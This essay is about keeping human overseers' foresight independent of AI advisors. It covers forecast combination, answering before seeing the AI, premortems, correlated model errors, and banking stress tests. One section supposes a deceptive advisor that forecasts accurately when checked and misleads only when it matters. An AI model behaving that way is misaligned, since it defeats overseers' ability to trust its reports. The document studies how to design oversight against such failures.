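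An AI advisor's task is harder than the ones in these contests because it has to predict both what will happen if the overseer approves a plan and what will happen otherwise. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year ago and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was ahead of an average smart person.

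A correct conditional forecast can still mislead officials about what a decision would cause. If they order power cuts during heatwaves, when more people die anyway, deaths may be higher in weeks with cuts. The forecast "if you cut the power, more people will die" could then be accurate even if the cuts save lives. The institute is testing whether AI can distinguish the effects of a decision from the effects of the conditions that prompted it. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

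### When people combine AI advice with their own judgement

An overseer who combines an AI's advice with their own knowledge may do worse than the AI would alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

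The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but the results fit the case against independence. In nearly all the experiments, though, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The losses could mean that people know nothing useful, or that they know something useful but give it too much weight. The later fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* favours the second explanation. It used the AI's verdicts where the AI was confident and human verdicts elsewhere, and this worked better than relying on either alone.

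### When a worse forecast still helps

Suppose an AI and a person each forecast the same quantity, such as the number of homes that will lose power. Neither is biased, so their errors average zero. The standard deviations of the errors are σA for the AI and σH for the person, with σA smaller, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. Someone combines the forecasts by giving the human one a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w. The weight that makes the combined error as small as possible is

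w = (σA² − ρσAσH) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH)

The bottom of this fraction is always positive, so the human forecast deserves a positive weight only if

ρ < σA / σH

The combined forecast then has an error variance of

σA²σH²(1 − ρ²) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH)

If a person's typical error is twice the AI's (σA = 1 and σH = 2), the AI's forecast alone has an error variance of 1, and the person's alone has a variance of 4.

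| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Error variance at that weight | Error variance if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 0.96 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.75 |

A forecaster much worse than the AI can therefore reduce the error by a fifth, but only if their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and their forecast gets a small weight. Weighting the two forecasts equally does worse than the AI alone in every row, though far better than the person alone. The meta-analysis shows the same pattern. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells came close to giving their own estimates and the AI's equal weight.

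On ForecastBench, the best AI's typical error is about 31 points and an ordinary human forecast's is about 37. At those error levels, giving the human forecast some weight would improve on the AI's forecast if the correlation between their errors is below 0.84. That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because both forecasts are wrong together whenever an event they reasonably rated unlikely happens, and this raises the correlation. The actual correlation can't be calculated from the published averages.

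The bot tournaments are a rough test of the principle. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding slightly weaker forecasters seems to have helped, although the differences are noisy. Teams of 30 or more did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus combines forecasts by simple medians and averages, so a crowd of poor forecasters gets far more weight than it would under the formula. The maker of one successful bot included the model Grok in its mix because Grok's forecasts correlated weakly with the others.

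### Learning from the tool

An overseer who works with a good AI advisor will probably become a better forecaster but may also become a worse check on it. Suppose the person in the table studies the advisor's reasoning for a year. Their typical error falls from 2 to 1.25 (an error variance of 4 falling to about 1.6), and the correlation with the AI's errors rises from 0 to 0.8. A test of their skill would show the improvement. But the correlation now equals σA/σH, so the best combination of the two forecasts gives theirs no weight, and the error variance of that combination has risen from 0.8 to 1.

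These numbers apply to someone who has learned to reproduce the advisor's judgement, including its mistakes, and adds a few unrelated slips. If the person instead keeps their own sources and averages their view with the AI's, their typical error falls to 1.12 and the correlation rises only to 0.45, well below the new threshold of 0.89. Combining the two forecasts can still bring the error variance down to 0.8, but whoever combines them has to know that half of the human forecast already comes from the AI's, and give it a weight of 40% rather than 20%. So the overseer loses their value as a check to the extent that the tool's view replaces what they would have found out themselves. Writing down a forecast before seeing the tool's would help to keep the two views distinct.

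Forecasters can also share a mistake without copying one another. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened, and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. AI forecasters didn't correct the error. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in the summer that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, during 2026. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September.

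Averaging would have helped little here, because the forecasts were biased in the same direction and the formula assumes no bias. The most accurate group in Todd's comparison was the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Someone choosing a panel carefully might well have left them out because they profit from optimism. Experts don't always do so badly on this subject. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on a hard mathematics benchmark, though 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. But superforecasters' general record is a poor guide to how well they would predict a new AI system's abilities, which its overseers need to know.

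### Outcomes missing from the question

Everyone in a forecasting contest gets the same questions, so missing an outcome that nobody thought to ask about can't lower anyone's score. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* calls getting the questions right "the part no leaderboard measures".

Such failures would barely change the advisor's average accuracy, even if someone did score them. Suppose officials approve 1,000 plans a year, and two lead to disasters that the advisor had given no chance of happening. Those two errors add 0.002 to its average Brier score. The gap between superforecasters' scores and ordinary people's on ForecastBench is about 20 times as large.

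A person can help with omissions without being a good forecaster. Once an official has thought of the phone masts, they can ask the advisor how likely the masts are to fail and use its answer. Naming an outcome doesn't dilute the AI's estimates in the way that averaging does. It does cost time, so it still has to pay for itself. If each disaster costs $50 million and the official would foresee one in 20 of them, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught the commands its automated check had missed, the review saves $5 million a year on average. Thirty false alarms at $100,000 each would use up $3 million of that before anyone paid the official. If the official would foresee only one disaster in 50, the saving drops to $2 million and the review loses money. (Apart from the one-in-20 rate, these figures are invented.)

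The argument for independent human forecasters is stronger for rare disasters than for routine estimates, but it depends on their noticing things the advisor misses. Asking the questions may not remain a human job either, as Good Judgment is itself building an AI tool to generate them.

Bots can also share a blind spot because of their instructions. Metaculus gave 65 of its own bots the same prompt, which included the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, but it would tend to lower every bot's estimate of the chance of an abrupt failure.

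### When the advisor's aims are in doubt

Using the formula assumes that the AI's errors are accidental and will resemble its past ones. That is reasonable for an honest advisor with a long record. But an advisor with some other aim could forecast accurately whenever someone will check and mislead only when it matters, and the formula would then give the human forecast no weight because the AI's record was so good. With such an advisor, a human forecast that disagrees with the AI's is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a number to average in. It can be less accurate than the AI's, but the advisor must not be able to shape it.

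A weak forecaster is still poor at detecting misleading advice. Suppose the advisor misleads on one plan in 1,000, and the overseer's own forecast leads them to object to 30% of misleading forecasts and 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 plans, they would object to about 100, and only about one objection in 330 would concern a misleading forecast. An organisation could tolerate that if it could settle each objection quickly and reliably, for example by sending an engineer to look at a substation. Otherwise people would soon learn to ignore the objections. A second AI model might raise better objections, but only if the organisation has reasons to trust it that don't depend on the first model.

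### Agency

Other arguments for human foresight would apply even if the advisor were honest and always right. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) define agency as the capacity to act effectively in the world, which requires people to predict the outcomes of their actions and to change things. They argue that an AI system designed to satisfy people's intentions can change those intentions, and that people may still feel in control when they aren't. In their simulations, a truthful and non-coercive AI could drastically change people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They conclude that developers should protect agency as a separate goal, because satisfying people's intentions won't protect it.

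One reply is that an overseer with an accurate AI forecast predicts outcomes better than one without it, and so has more agency by this definition. Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to increasingly replace people in judging whether an action preserves human agency, so their remedy relies on AI foresight. Their argument supports keeping people able to set goals and refuse plans more clearly than it supports having them predict consequences without help. But an overseer who can predict outcomes only with the AI loses that ability whenever its owner withdraws or alters it. Occasional practice at forecasting without the AI might be enough to prevent this.

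### Deep uncertainty

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is about decisions that are hard to reverse and that change the people who make them, such as choosing a career. People can't fully judge such a future in advance because living through it may change what they value. Ji argues that a probability or score can "recast radical uncertainty as ordinary uncertainty", making a future look more settled than it is. An official might likewise read "3% chance of lasting unrest" without realising that nothing like the planned power cuts has happened before. The film-question experiments offer some indirect support, since people with access to AI almost stopped answering "I don't know".

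But a human forecaster who writes down 3% makes the same mistake. When the uncertainty is too deep for a probability, the forecaster can say so, and an AI advisor could too if its designers allowed it to decline. Ji accepts that estimates are useful in ordinary decisions, which make up most of an overseer's work, and AI systems now do well on some questions about novel, one-off events. The argument is stronger for people who have to live with a decision than for the official who approves it. A family deciding whether to leave a district with unreliable power needs more than an accurate estimate of outages, and a second forecast from an independent official wouldn't supply what is missing.

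### Shared knowledge

The economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) suggests that accurate AI advice could eventually undermine the knowledge people need to use it. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how power grids fail, and local knowledge, such as which masts serve a district. People who work something out for themselves gain local knowledge and also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. AI supplies only local knowledge. As it becomes more accurate, people make less effort and add less to general knowledge.

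General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is its precision (one divided by the variance of people's errors about it), then

1 / (next period's X) = 1 / (X + new contributions) + Σ²

where Σ² is the uncertainty that changes in the world add each period. Suppose new contributions are 1 and Σ² is 0.05. Precision then holds steady at 4, since 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If AI advice halves the contributions, precision falls towards 2.9. It then falls further, because local answers are worth less to people with less general knowledge, so they make even less effort.

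Whether general knowledge falls to nothing depends on how readily people cut back their effort. In the model, the disutility of effort e is e^α/α, and an α close to 1 means effort responds strongly to incentives. If α is below 1.25, a community with too little general knowledge loses the rest, and AI that is accurate enough brings every community to that point. If α is above 1.25, knowledge declines without vanishing. Welfare can therefore rise with AI accuracy at first and then fall. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper describes a drastic remedy, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The summary also notes that mandatory training makes people's learning less sensitive to AI, which is a reason to require overseers to work out some consequences themselves even when the AI would do it better.

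Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reply that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but some of that discussion may have moved to private channels. They also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, citing AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026, which strengthens the objection. Acemoglu and colleagues do include AI-generated knowledge in an extension of the model. General knowledge then no longer disappears completely, but it can still shrink unless the AI's contribution substitutes well enough for human effort.

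For an overseer, the model may also reverse which kind of knowledge comes from the human and which from the AI. An AI advisor probably knows more than the official about how grids fail in general, and less about the wiring in one district. In that case, the official's local enquiries supply the scarcer knowledge. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare, and it requires neither a moratorium nor less accurate AI. An official who discovers that the masts have only two hours of battery power should record it where the next official and the next version of the advisor will find it.

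## How can one decision be set up to keep the overseer's forecast independent?

An official who knows the phone masts have two hours of battery power may still not mention it after reading a confident forecast that leaves the masts out. The designer of the approval process can make this less likely by changing when the official sees the forecast, what it shows, how the official looks for problems, and whether a second model gives its own view. The evidence for these changes is uneven. Most of it comes from medicine, and nearly all of it measures whether people reached the right answer rather than how many outcomes they thought of.

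### Forecasting before seeing the advisor's answer

In the simplest design, the overseer writes down the outcomes they expect, with a probability for each, before opening the advisor's forecast. They can revise their own forecast afterwards. This should weaken anchoring, because the first figures the overseer sees are their own. It also makes them search for outcomes before seeing a tidy list that can lead them to stop looking.

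Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Seventy doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with help from a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first. Others answered first, using ordinary medical references, then saw the AI's analysis and had to decide whether to revise their answers. The doctors who answered first averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it from the start averaged 85%.

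The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 16%. The AI alone averaged 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial therefore mostly shows how much answering first lowers performance when the advisor is better than the person. It gives no separate results for the cases the AI got wrong, where answering first ought to help.

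*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* compares trainee teachers who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing an AI recommendation with those who chose afterward. Judging first helped mainly when the recommendation was wrong. In those cases, trainees who judged first were more accurate and less likely to repeat the bad plan or the argument for it. Trainees who saw a wrong recommendation before judging did worse than people with no AI, although the no-AI group followed a somewhat different procedure.

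In *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found that those who had to record a provisional diagnosis agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites other research in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis, but did little for those who had.

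The value of answering first depends on how often the advisor is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that answering first raises an overseer's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the advisor is wrong and lowers it by 3 points when the advisor is right. Answering first then improves overall accuracy only if the advisor is wrong more than 23% of the time, and a good advisor won't be wrong that often on routine approvals. But if the mistakes that answering first prevents do ten times as much damage as the ones it adds, the threshold falls to about 3%.

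Answering first also doesn't remove the advisor's influence. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted radiographs alone and then with AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. At these overall rates, looking at the feedback improves accuracy on average unless the feedback is wrong about three-quarters of the time or more. In the Anthropic trial, analysts who had already taken a side usually switched when the agent disagreed. But they hadn't had to write down a forecast and their reasons for it, which might have made switching harder.

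It may also help to record how confident the official is in their forecast, so that if they switch to the AI's, a later reader can tell whether they gave up a guess or a firm belief. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants' first answers to puzzles differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. If people at one level of confidence switched half the time, those one level higher would switch about 37% of the time.

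The design probably protects the list of outcomes better than the probabilities, but this is a guess that these experiments didn't test. An official may abandon a 30% estimate after seeing a more confident estimate of 5%, but an outcome they have written down stays on the list unless somebody deletes it.

The overseer's forecast also needs to stay hidden from the advisor. In the trial with doctors, the AI had instructions to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received the case and the answers together. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases and found that all three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the doctor's answers and 3% when it hadn't. An official who gives the advisor a list of worries and gets the same list back could easily mistake it for confirmation.

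Answering before seeing the AI's advice adds little time to a major decision. Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group. Leaving out six participants who didn't follow the instructions raises the answer-first figure to 723 seconds, a difference of 92 seconds. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung-scan studies, estimates that reading the scan before seeing the software's marks adds about 78 seconds, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. A minute or two hardly matters when approving a rule for power cuts. For an overseer who approves 300 agent commands a day, however, an extra 92 seconds per command would add almost eight hours.

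### Interfaces that force reflection

Designers can also slow people down without asking for a full forecast. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One interface made them choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. People using these interfaces still accepted some wrong suggestions, but fewer than people who saw the AI's answer and explanation immediately.

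The participants gave the worst ratings to the interfaces that reduced overreliance most. The interfaces also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, and an organisation can't assume that all its overseers enjoy it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes the same conflict between effectiveness and popularity in its review of earlier research, and notes that people rely less on bad advice when they have more to gain from checking it.

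Unpopularity matters because people can complete a step they dislike without thinking it through. An official can satisfy the form by typing "no concerns". Guided questions may work better than a delay alone. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

### Changing what the advisor shows

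An advisor could make the best case for every option instead of recommending one, which would address the one-sided advice in the Anthropic trial. According to KIberblick, the researchers suggest that agents do this or ask for the user's opinion first. The trial didn't test either remedy. The closest evidence comes from the debate experiments, whose results are mixed.

A case for each alternative can help an overseer more than a list of them. In the radiology experiment on medical explanations, doctors did 9.7% better when the AI showed its reasoning step by step than when it listed possible diagnoses. The reasoning gave them something to check. But persuasive reasoning can also mislead, and *Is That Clear?* cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations and sources can also make people less willing to ask follow-up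 questions, which is a problem if the official would otherwise have asked about the phone masts.

An advisor can avoid false precision by giving a range. "Between 1% and 8%" gives an overseer less of a single number to anchor on than "3%", and shows how little the advisor knows. *First Impressions* also cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing a model's confidence helped people trust it to the right degree. The researchers found that this wasn't enough to improve the final decisions, because people also needed to know something the model didn't. A range for hospital failures, however wide, also gives the overseer no information about the masts.

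To address omissions, the advisor needs to state what it didn't model. The fault-tree experiments suggest that a general warning such as "this list may be incomplete" helps little. A specific statement, such as "this forecast does not cover communications or anything after the first two hours", shows the overseer where to look for what is missing. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends a stricter rule for medical software, which should give no result for inputs it doesn't support.

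*Warning people about the risk of AI error* offers some indirect support for warnings. Participants classified 60 pictures of tissue samples with advice from a fictional AI that was wrong about ten of them, always in the same way, then classified more pictures without advice. Warned participants carried less of the AI's bias into this later work. But they could see the AI's mistakes by looking at the pictures. An official warned that an outcome is missing still has to think of that outcome, and designers can only warn about gaps they know of.

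An advisor can also direct an overseer's attention without recommending a conclusion. In an article first published by INSEAD, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players. At critical moments, an accurate AI either revealed the best move or only alerted players that the decision was important. Both kinds of help were better than none. Revealing the best move improved that move more, but players then made more mistakes on the following moves. Players who received only the alert played those later moves better.

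The alert gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, and gave weaker players less. It also takes time to use, so it suits a planner more than a controller with seconds to act. An alert such as "communications are critical in this district" might let a knowledgeable official work out the rest, but the advisor must first identify that communications matter.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

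When neither the advisor nor its designers know about a gap, a person has to find it. One way to look for it is a premortem, in which the people considering a plan imagine that it has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*. It helps keep people from ending the search too early, because once they have accepted that the plan failed, they can't answer that nothing is likely to go wrong.

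The idea draws on research into prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as though it had already happened. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people wrote longer explanations, with more specific events, when they treated the outcome as certain. It didn't seem to matter whether the event was in the past or the future. An official should therefore start from "the power cut killed someone" rather than "the power cut might kill someone".

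Klein's article reports that this research found a 30% improvement in people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes, and many guides to premortems repeat the figure. The experiments don't support the claim as stated, because they compared the length and content of explanations, which doesn't establish that the additional reasons were right.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than a general critique, a list of pros and cons, or a list of cons alone. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and a method that makes people doubt every plan would produce the same result.

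Neither experiment involved an AI advisor. The closest result with AI comes from the software team that looked for what the AI had missed and found slightly more risks than people working alone. A premortem could use the same instruction. After reading the advisor's list, the official would imagine that the cut went badly for a reason the list doesn't contain. This would stop them from retelling the listed outcomes, which would otherwise come to mind most easily.

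The official could ask the advisor to do a premortem too, and it would probably produce more reasons in less time. The advisor's premortem can recover outcomes that are in the consequence model but were missing from the first forecast. But if the model has no information about what powers the masts, imagining failure won't add it.

A short premortem might take each person 15 minutes, and somebody then has to check the dangers it turns up, most of which will be unlikely or already under control. Without a quick way to check them, such as calling the phone company, the official will have a longer list of worries and no better idea of whether to approve the plan.

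### Asking a second AI model

A second model costs far less than a second official and can forecast in seconds. It helps with mistakes that only the first model makes, including leaving out outcomes it could have listed. It helps less the more often both models make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four possible answers, so random errors would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve.

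Suppose an overseer gets a second opinion from another model, and each model gets 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, only about 0.4% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Then about 3.4% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. Agreement is still reassuring, since 3.4% is much lower than 10%, but an overseer who assumed independent errors would underestimate the risk by a factor of about eight.

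The same problem affects lists. The advisor in the power-cut example leaves out two of ten outcomes. The figures below, again based on invented probabilities, show how many of those outcomes would be expected to remain missing after another person or system makes a separate list.

| Who makes the second list | Chance of missing each omitted outcome | Outcomes still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 2.0 |
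| A model with unrelated gaps | 20% | 0.4 |
| A model with similar gaps | 60% | 1.2 |
| A person with independent foresight | 40% | 0.8 |
| A person who rarely notices what the advisor misses | 95% | 1.9 |

So a model that finds 80% of outcomes overall can be less useful than a person who finds 60%, if the model's gaps are similar to the advisor's. But the reviewer in the last row, which is based on the roughly 5% of missed commands that Anthropic's testers caught, does worse than either model. Choosing between a second model and a second person therefore requires measuring how many of the advisor's omissions each one finds.

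A second model helps least when it is given the first one's forecast, comes from the same family, or works from the same incomplete records. If neither model has the masts' wiring diagrams, both forecasts will rely on guesswork. Giving the second model different data, such as the phone company's maintenance files, may therefore help more than buying it from a different company. Disagreement between the models is often the most useful result because it shows the official where to investigate, though somebody has to spend time resolving it.

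### One approval from start to finish

In this invented example, a utility proposes a rule that would cut power to each district for up to three hours during a shortage. The official has to approve it before winter, which leaves an afternoon to spend on the decision. The table shows how the approval would work under a procedure that combines these designs.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
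| 1. Own forecast | The official lists five harms, including failed dialysis machines, with probabilities and a confidence rating for each. | Tested with AI advisors, but on choosing answers, not listing consequences |
| 2. Premortem | The official imagines that a resident died during a cut. One explanation is that nobody could call an ambulance, so the official adds phone masts. | Borrowed from research on planning |
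| 3. Sealing | The system stores the list where neither AI model can read it. | Untested, though the trial with doctors shows why it may be needed |
| 4. Two forecasts | The advisor and a second model, which has different data, work separately. Both omit the masts. | Researchers have measured shared errors between models, but not the benefit to overseers |
| 5. Presentation | The advisor argues for and against the rule, gives ranges, and states that it didn't model communications. | Partly tested with AI advisors; the statement about gaps is mostly borrowed from the fault-tree work |
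| 6. Comparison | The official merges the lists and investigates every serious outcome that appears on only one. | Untested as a way to find missing consequences |
| 7. Final decision | The official records the decision and the reason for each changed estimate. | Recommended for medical AI |

At step 6, the official asks the phone company about the masts and learns that their batteries last two hours. The official can then ask the advisor what would happen if each district lost its phone signal for the third hour, and use its answer. The official approves the rule with a limit of 90 minutes per district. Shorter cuts mean rotating through more districts, so the advisor has to rerun its forecast for the new plan.

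The record from step 7 can be used to check whether the procedure is working. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both useful corrections and changes from right to wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, uses a related measure, the share of cases in which people kept a correct answer when the AI's was wrong. For the power cuts, someone would need to find out what happened in the districts before calculating either measure.

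Nobody has tested the steps together, and they could interfere with one another. A premortem lowers people's confidence in a plan. If it also lowers their confidence in their own forecast, they may defer to the advisor more, as the puzzle experiment suggests. An organisation could guard against this by having the official finish assigning probabilities before the premortem and use the premortem only to add outcomes.

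## What can institutions do to keep foresight independent over time?

A careful approval procedure can become routine paperwork after many uses. Banks had this problem before 2008, when their formal exercise for imagining disasters gave them little warning.

### Stress tests

A stress test estimates what a given disaster would do to a bank. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Choose a scenario, such as house prices falling by a quarter while unemployment doubles.
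2. Estimate the losses on each kind of loan. The bank might lose 6% of its $60 billion in mortgages and 8% of its $40 billion in business loans, or $6.8 billion in total.
3. Work out how much capital is left. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else's. If the bank starts with $8 billion and earns $1 billion during the slump, it ends with $2.2 billion.
4. Compare the result with the minimum the bank needs. If that is $4 billion, the bank has to raise another $1.8 billion or take less risk.

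An exercise tests only what someone puts in the scenario. Haldane (2009), in *Why banks failed the stress test*, recalls a seminar at which British officials asked banks which disasters they routinely tested for. The disasters the banks named were very mild.

Disaster myopia was part of the explanation. Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, uses this term for people's tendency to underestimate disasters that haven't happened lately. Banks' models also underestimated them because the data came from a calm decade. British banks had to simulate the kind of shock that comes once in 25 years. In the 25 years before 2007, economic growth was never lower than −1.4%, but in records going back to 1857, the average one-in-25-year figure was −3.8%.

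Banks also struggled to see how trouble elsewhere would affect them. When Haldane recalculated British banks' value-at-risk assuming that other banks were also in difficulty, the median rose by about 40%.

One banker at the seminar gave the simpler explanation that nobody had any reason to run a severe test and show it to management. In a shock that bad, they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. Later, officials asked banks to test a scenario much like the crisis then under way. Some replied that it would take months, because they ran such tests only once a year to satisfy the regulator. Haldane concluded that banks were using stress tests to manage regulation instead of risk. An official whose premortem could delay a popular plan has a similar reason to imagine only mild failures.

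### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the events that could cause it. For the same bank:

1. Define failure. The bank might fail if its capital drops below $4 billion, or if it can't make tomorrow's payments.
2. Work out what it would take. With $8 billion of capital and $1 billion of earnings, the bank reaches the first limit after losing $5 billion.
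3. List the events that could do this. Losing just over 8% of the mortgages would be enough, as would losing 5% of every loan.
4. Decide which of these events, or combinations of them, are plausible, and prepare for them.

This is a quantitative premortem, and it could have helped AIG. Starting from "AIG has run out of cash", participants would have had to ask who could demand cash from the company. The answer was in AIG's own contracts, so the exercise could have brought a fact the company already had into the decision, though it couldn't have supplied one that none of the participants knew.

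A utility could hold a similar exercise every year. Staff could start from "an ambulance didn't come during a planned power cut" and work back to phone masts, traffic lights and fuel pumps. They should probably do this before asking an AI advisor to, for the same reasons that it helps to write down a forecast first.

### Whose scenario?

Haldane wanted the authorities to write the severe scenarios, partly because they ought to be less prone to disaster myopia than banks. But in the same speech he said that a long calm is just as likely to mislead officials, and that the tests they had required relied too much on the good years.

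Under his plan, all banks would regularly test the same scenarios, so supervisors could compare their results and models. Supervisors would then feed the banks' responses back into the scenario and run it again, because banks cause further losses when they all sell at once. Executives would have to explain how they would respond, and there was a case for publishing the results.

Every bank may prepare only for the disaster in the supervisor's scenario. Haldane tried to prevent this by making the official scenario "one (and only one) input" to a bank's own tests. But a bank that must publish its result on the official scenario will work hardest on that one. Comparing models across banks, as the Totem price survey does, also can't reveal a mistake they all share.

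A supervisor's test can also leave out the outcome that matters. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European Union's test in July 2011 and needed a state rescue that October. The test measured capital, but Dexia ran short of funding. Dexia is only one case. To judge whether official tests add foresight overall, researchers would have to compare the losses those tests reveal with the losses banks' own tests had already found, and check whether banks' own scenarios become more alike over the years.

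A regulator that set standard scenarios for AI advisors would face the same trade-off. It could also ask each utility to submit a disaster scenario of its own, and share the best ones.

### Independent validation of models

Banks also employ people to look for faults in the models themselves. The main US guidance on this work was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with two other bank regulators and expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

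Under the guidance, reviewers validate a model by examining its design, assumptions and data, comparing its output with what happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts. These experts need the skill to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. The bankers who kept using models they distrusted were skilled enough to find problems but lacked the standing to get them fixed.

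Examining the assumptions is the part most likely to expose a blind spot before it does harm. A reviewer who asked how Moody's CDO model accounted for a nationwide fall in house prices would have learned that the model left out that possibility.

Comparing forecasts with results works only after the event, and it is easy to do in the wrong direction. A validator might check each of the eight harms on the AI advisor's list against the utility's incident log and find all eight forecasts accurate. To notice that the list left out the phone masts, the validator has to start from the incidents and check each one against the list.

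The guidance has two serious limitations for anyone overseeing modern AI. Banks won't face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it covers a statistical model of loan defaults but not a chatbot that a bank's risk committee uses to identify what could go wrong.

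The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a joint issuer of the guidance, withdrew its earlier documents on model risk at the same time. The regulators said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI. According to an opinion article in American Banker, bankers are meanwhile left to work out many of the questions about AI agents on their own.

In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that does cover these systems. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework suggests matching controls to the harm a failure could cause, however simple the technology. A basic program that can move money may need closer supervision than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains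 that the framework sets no enforceable standards either. But the framework suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

According to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026), AI now comes up in every routine bank examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and examiners ask how banks organise human review. They have not required any particular method.

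### Keeping overseers able to do the work

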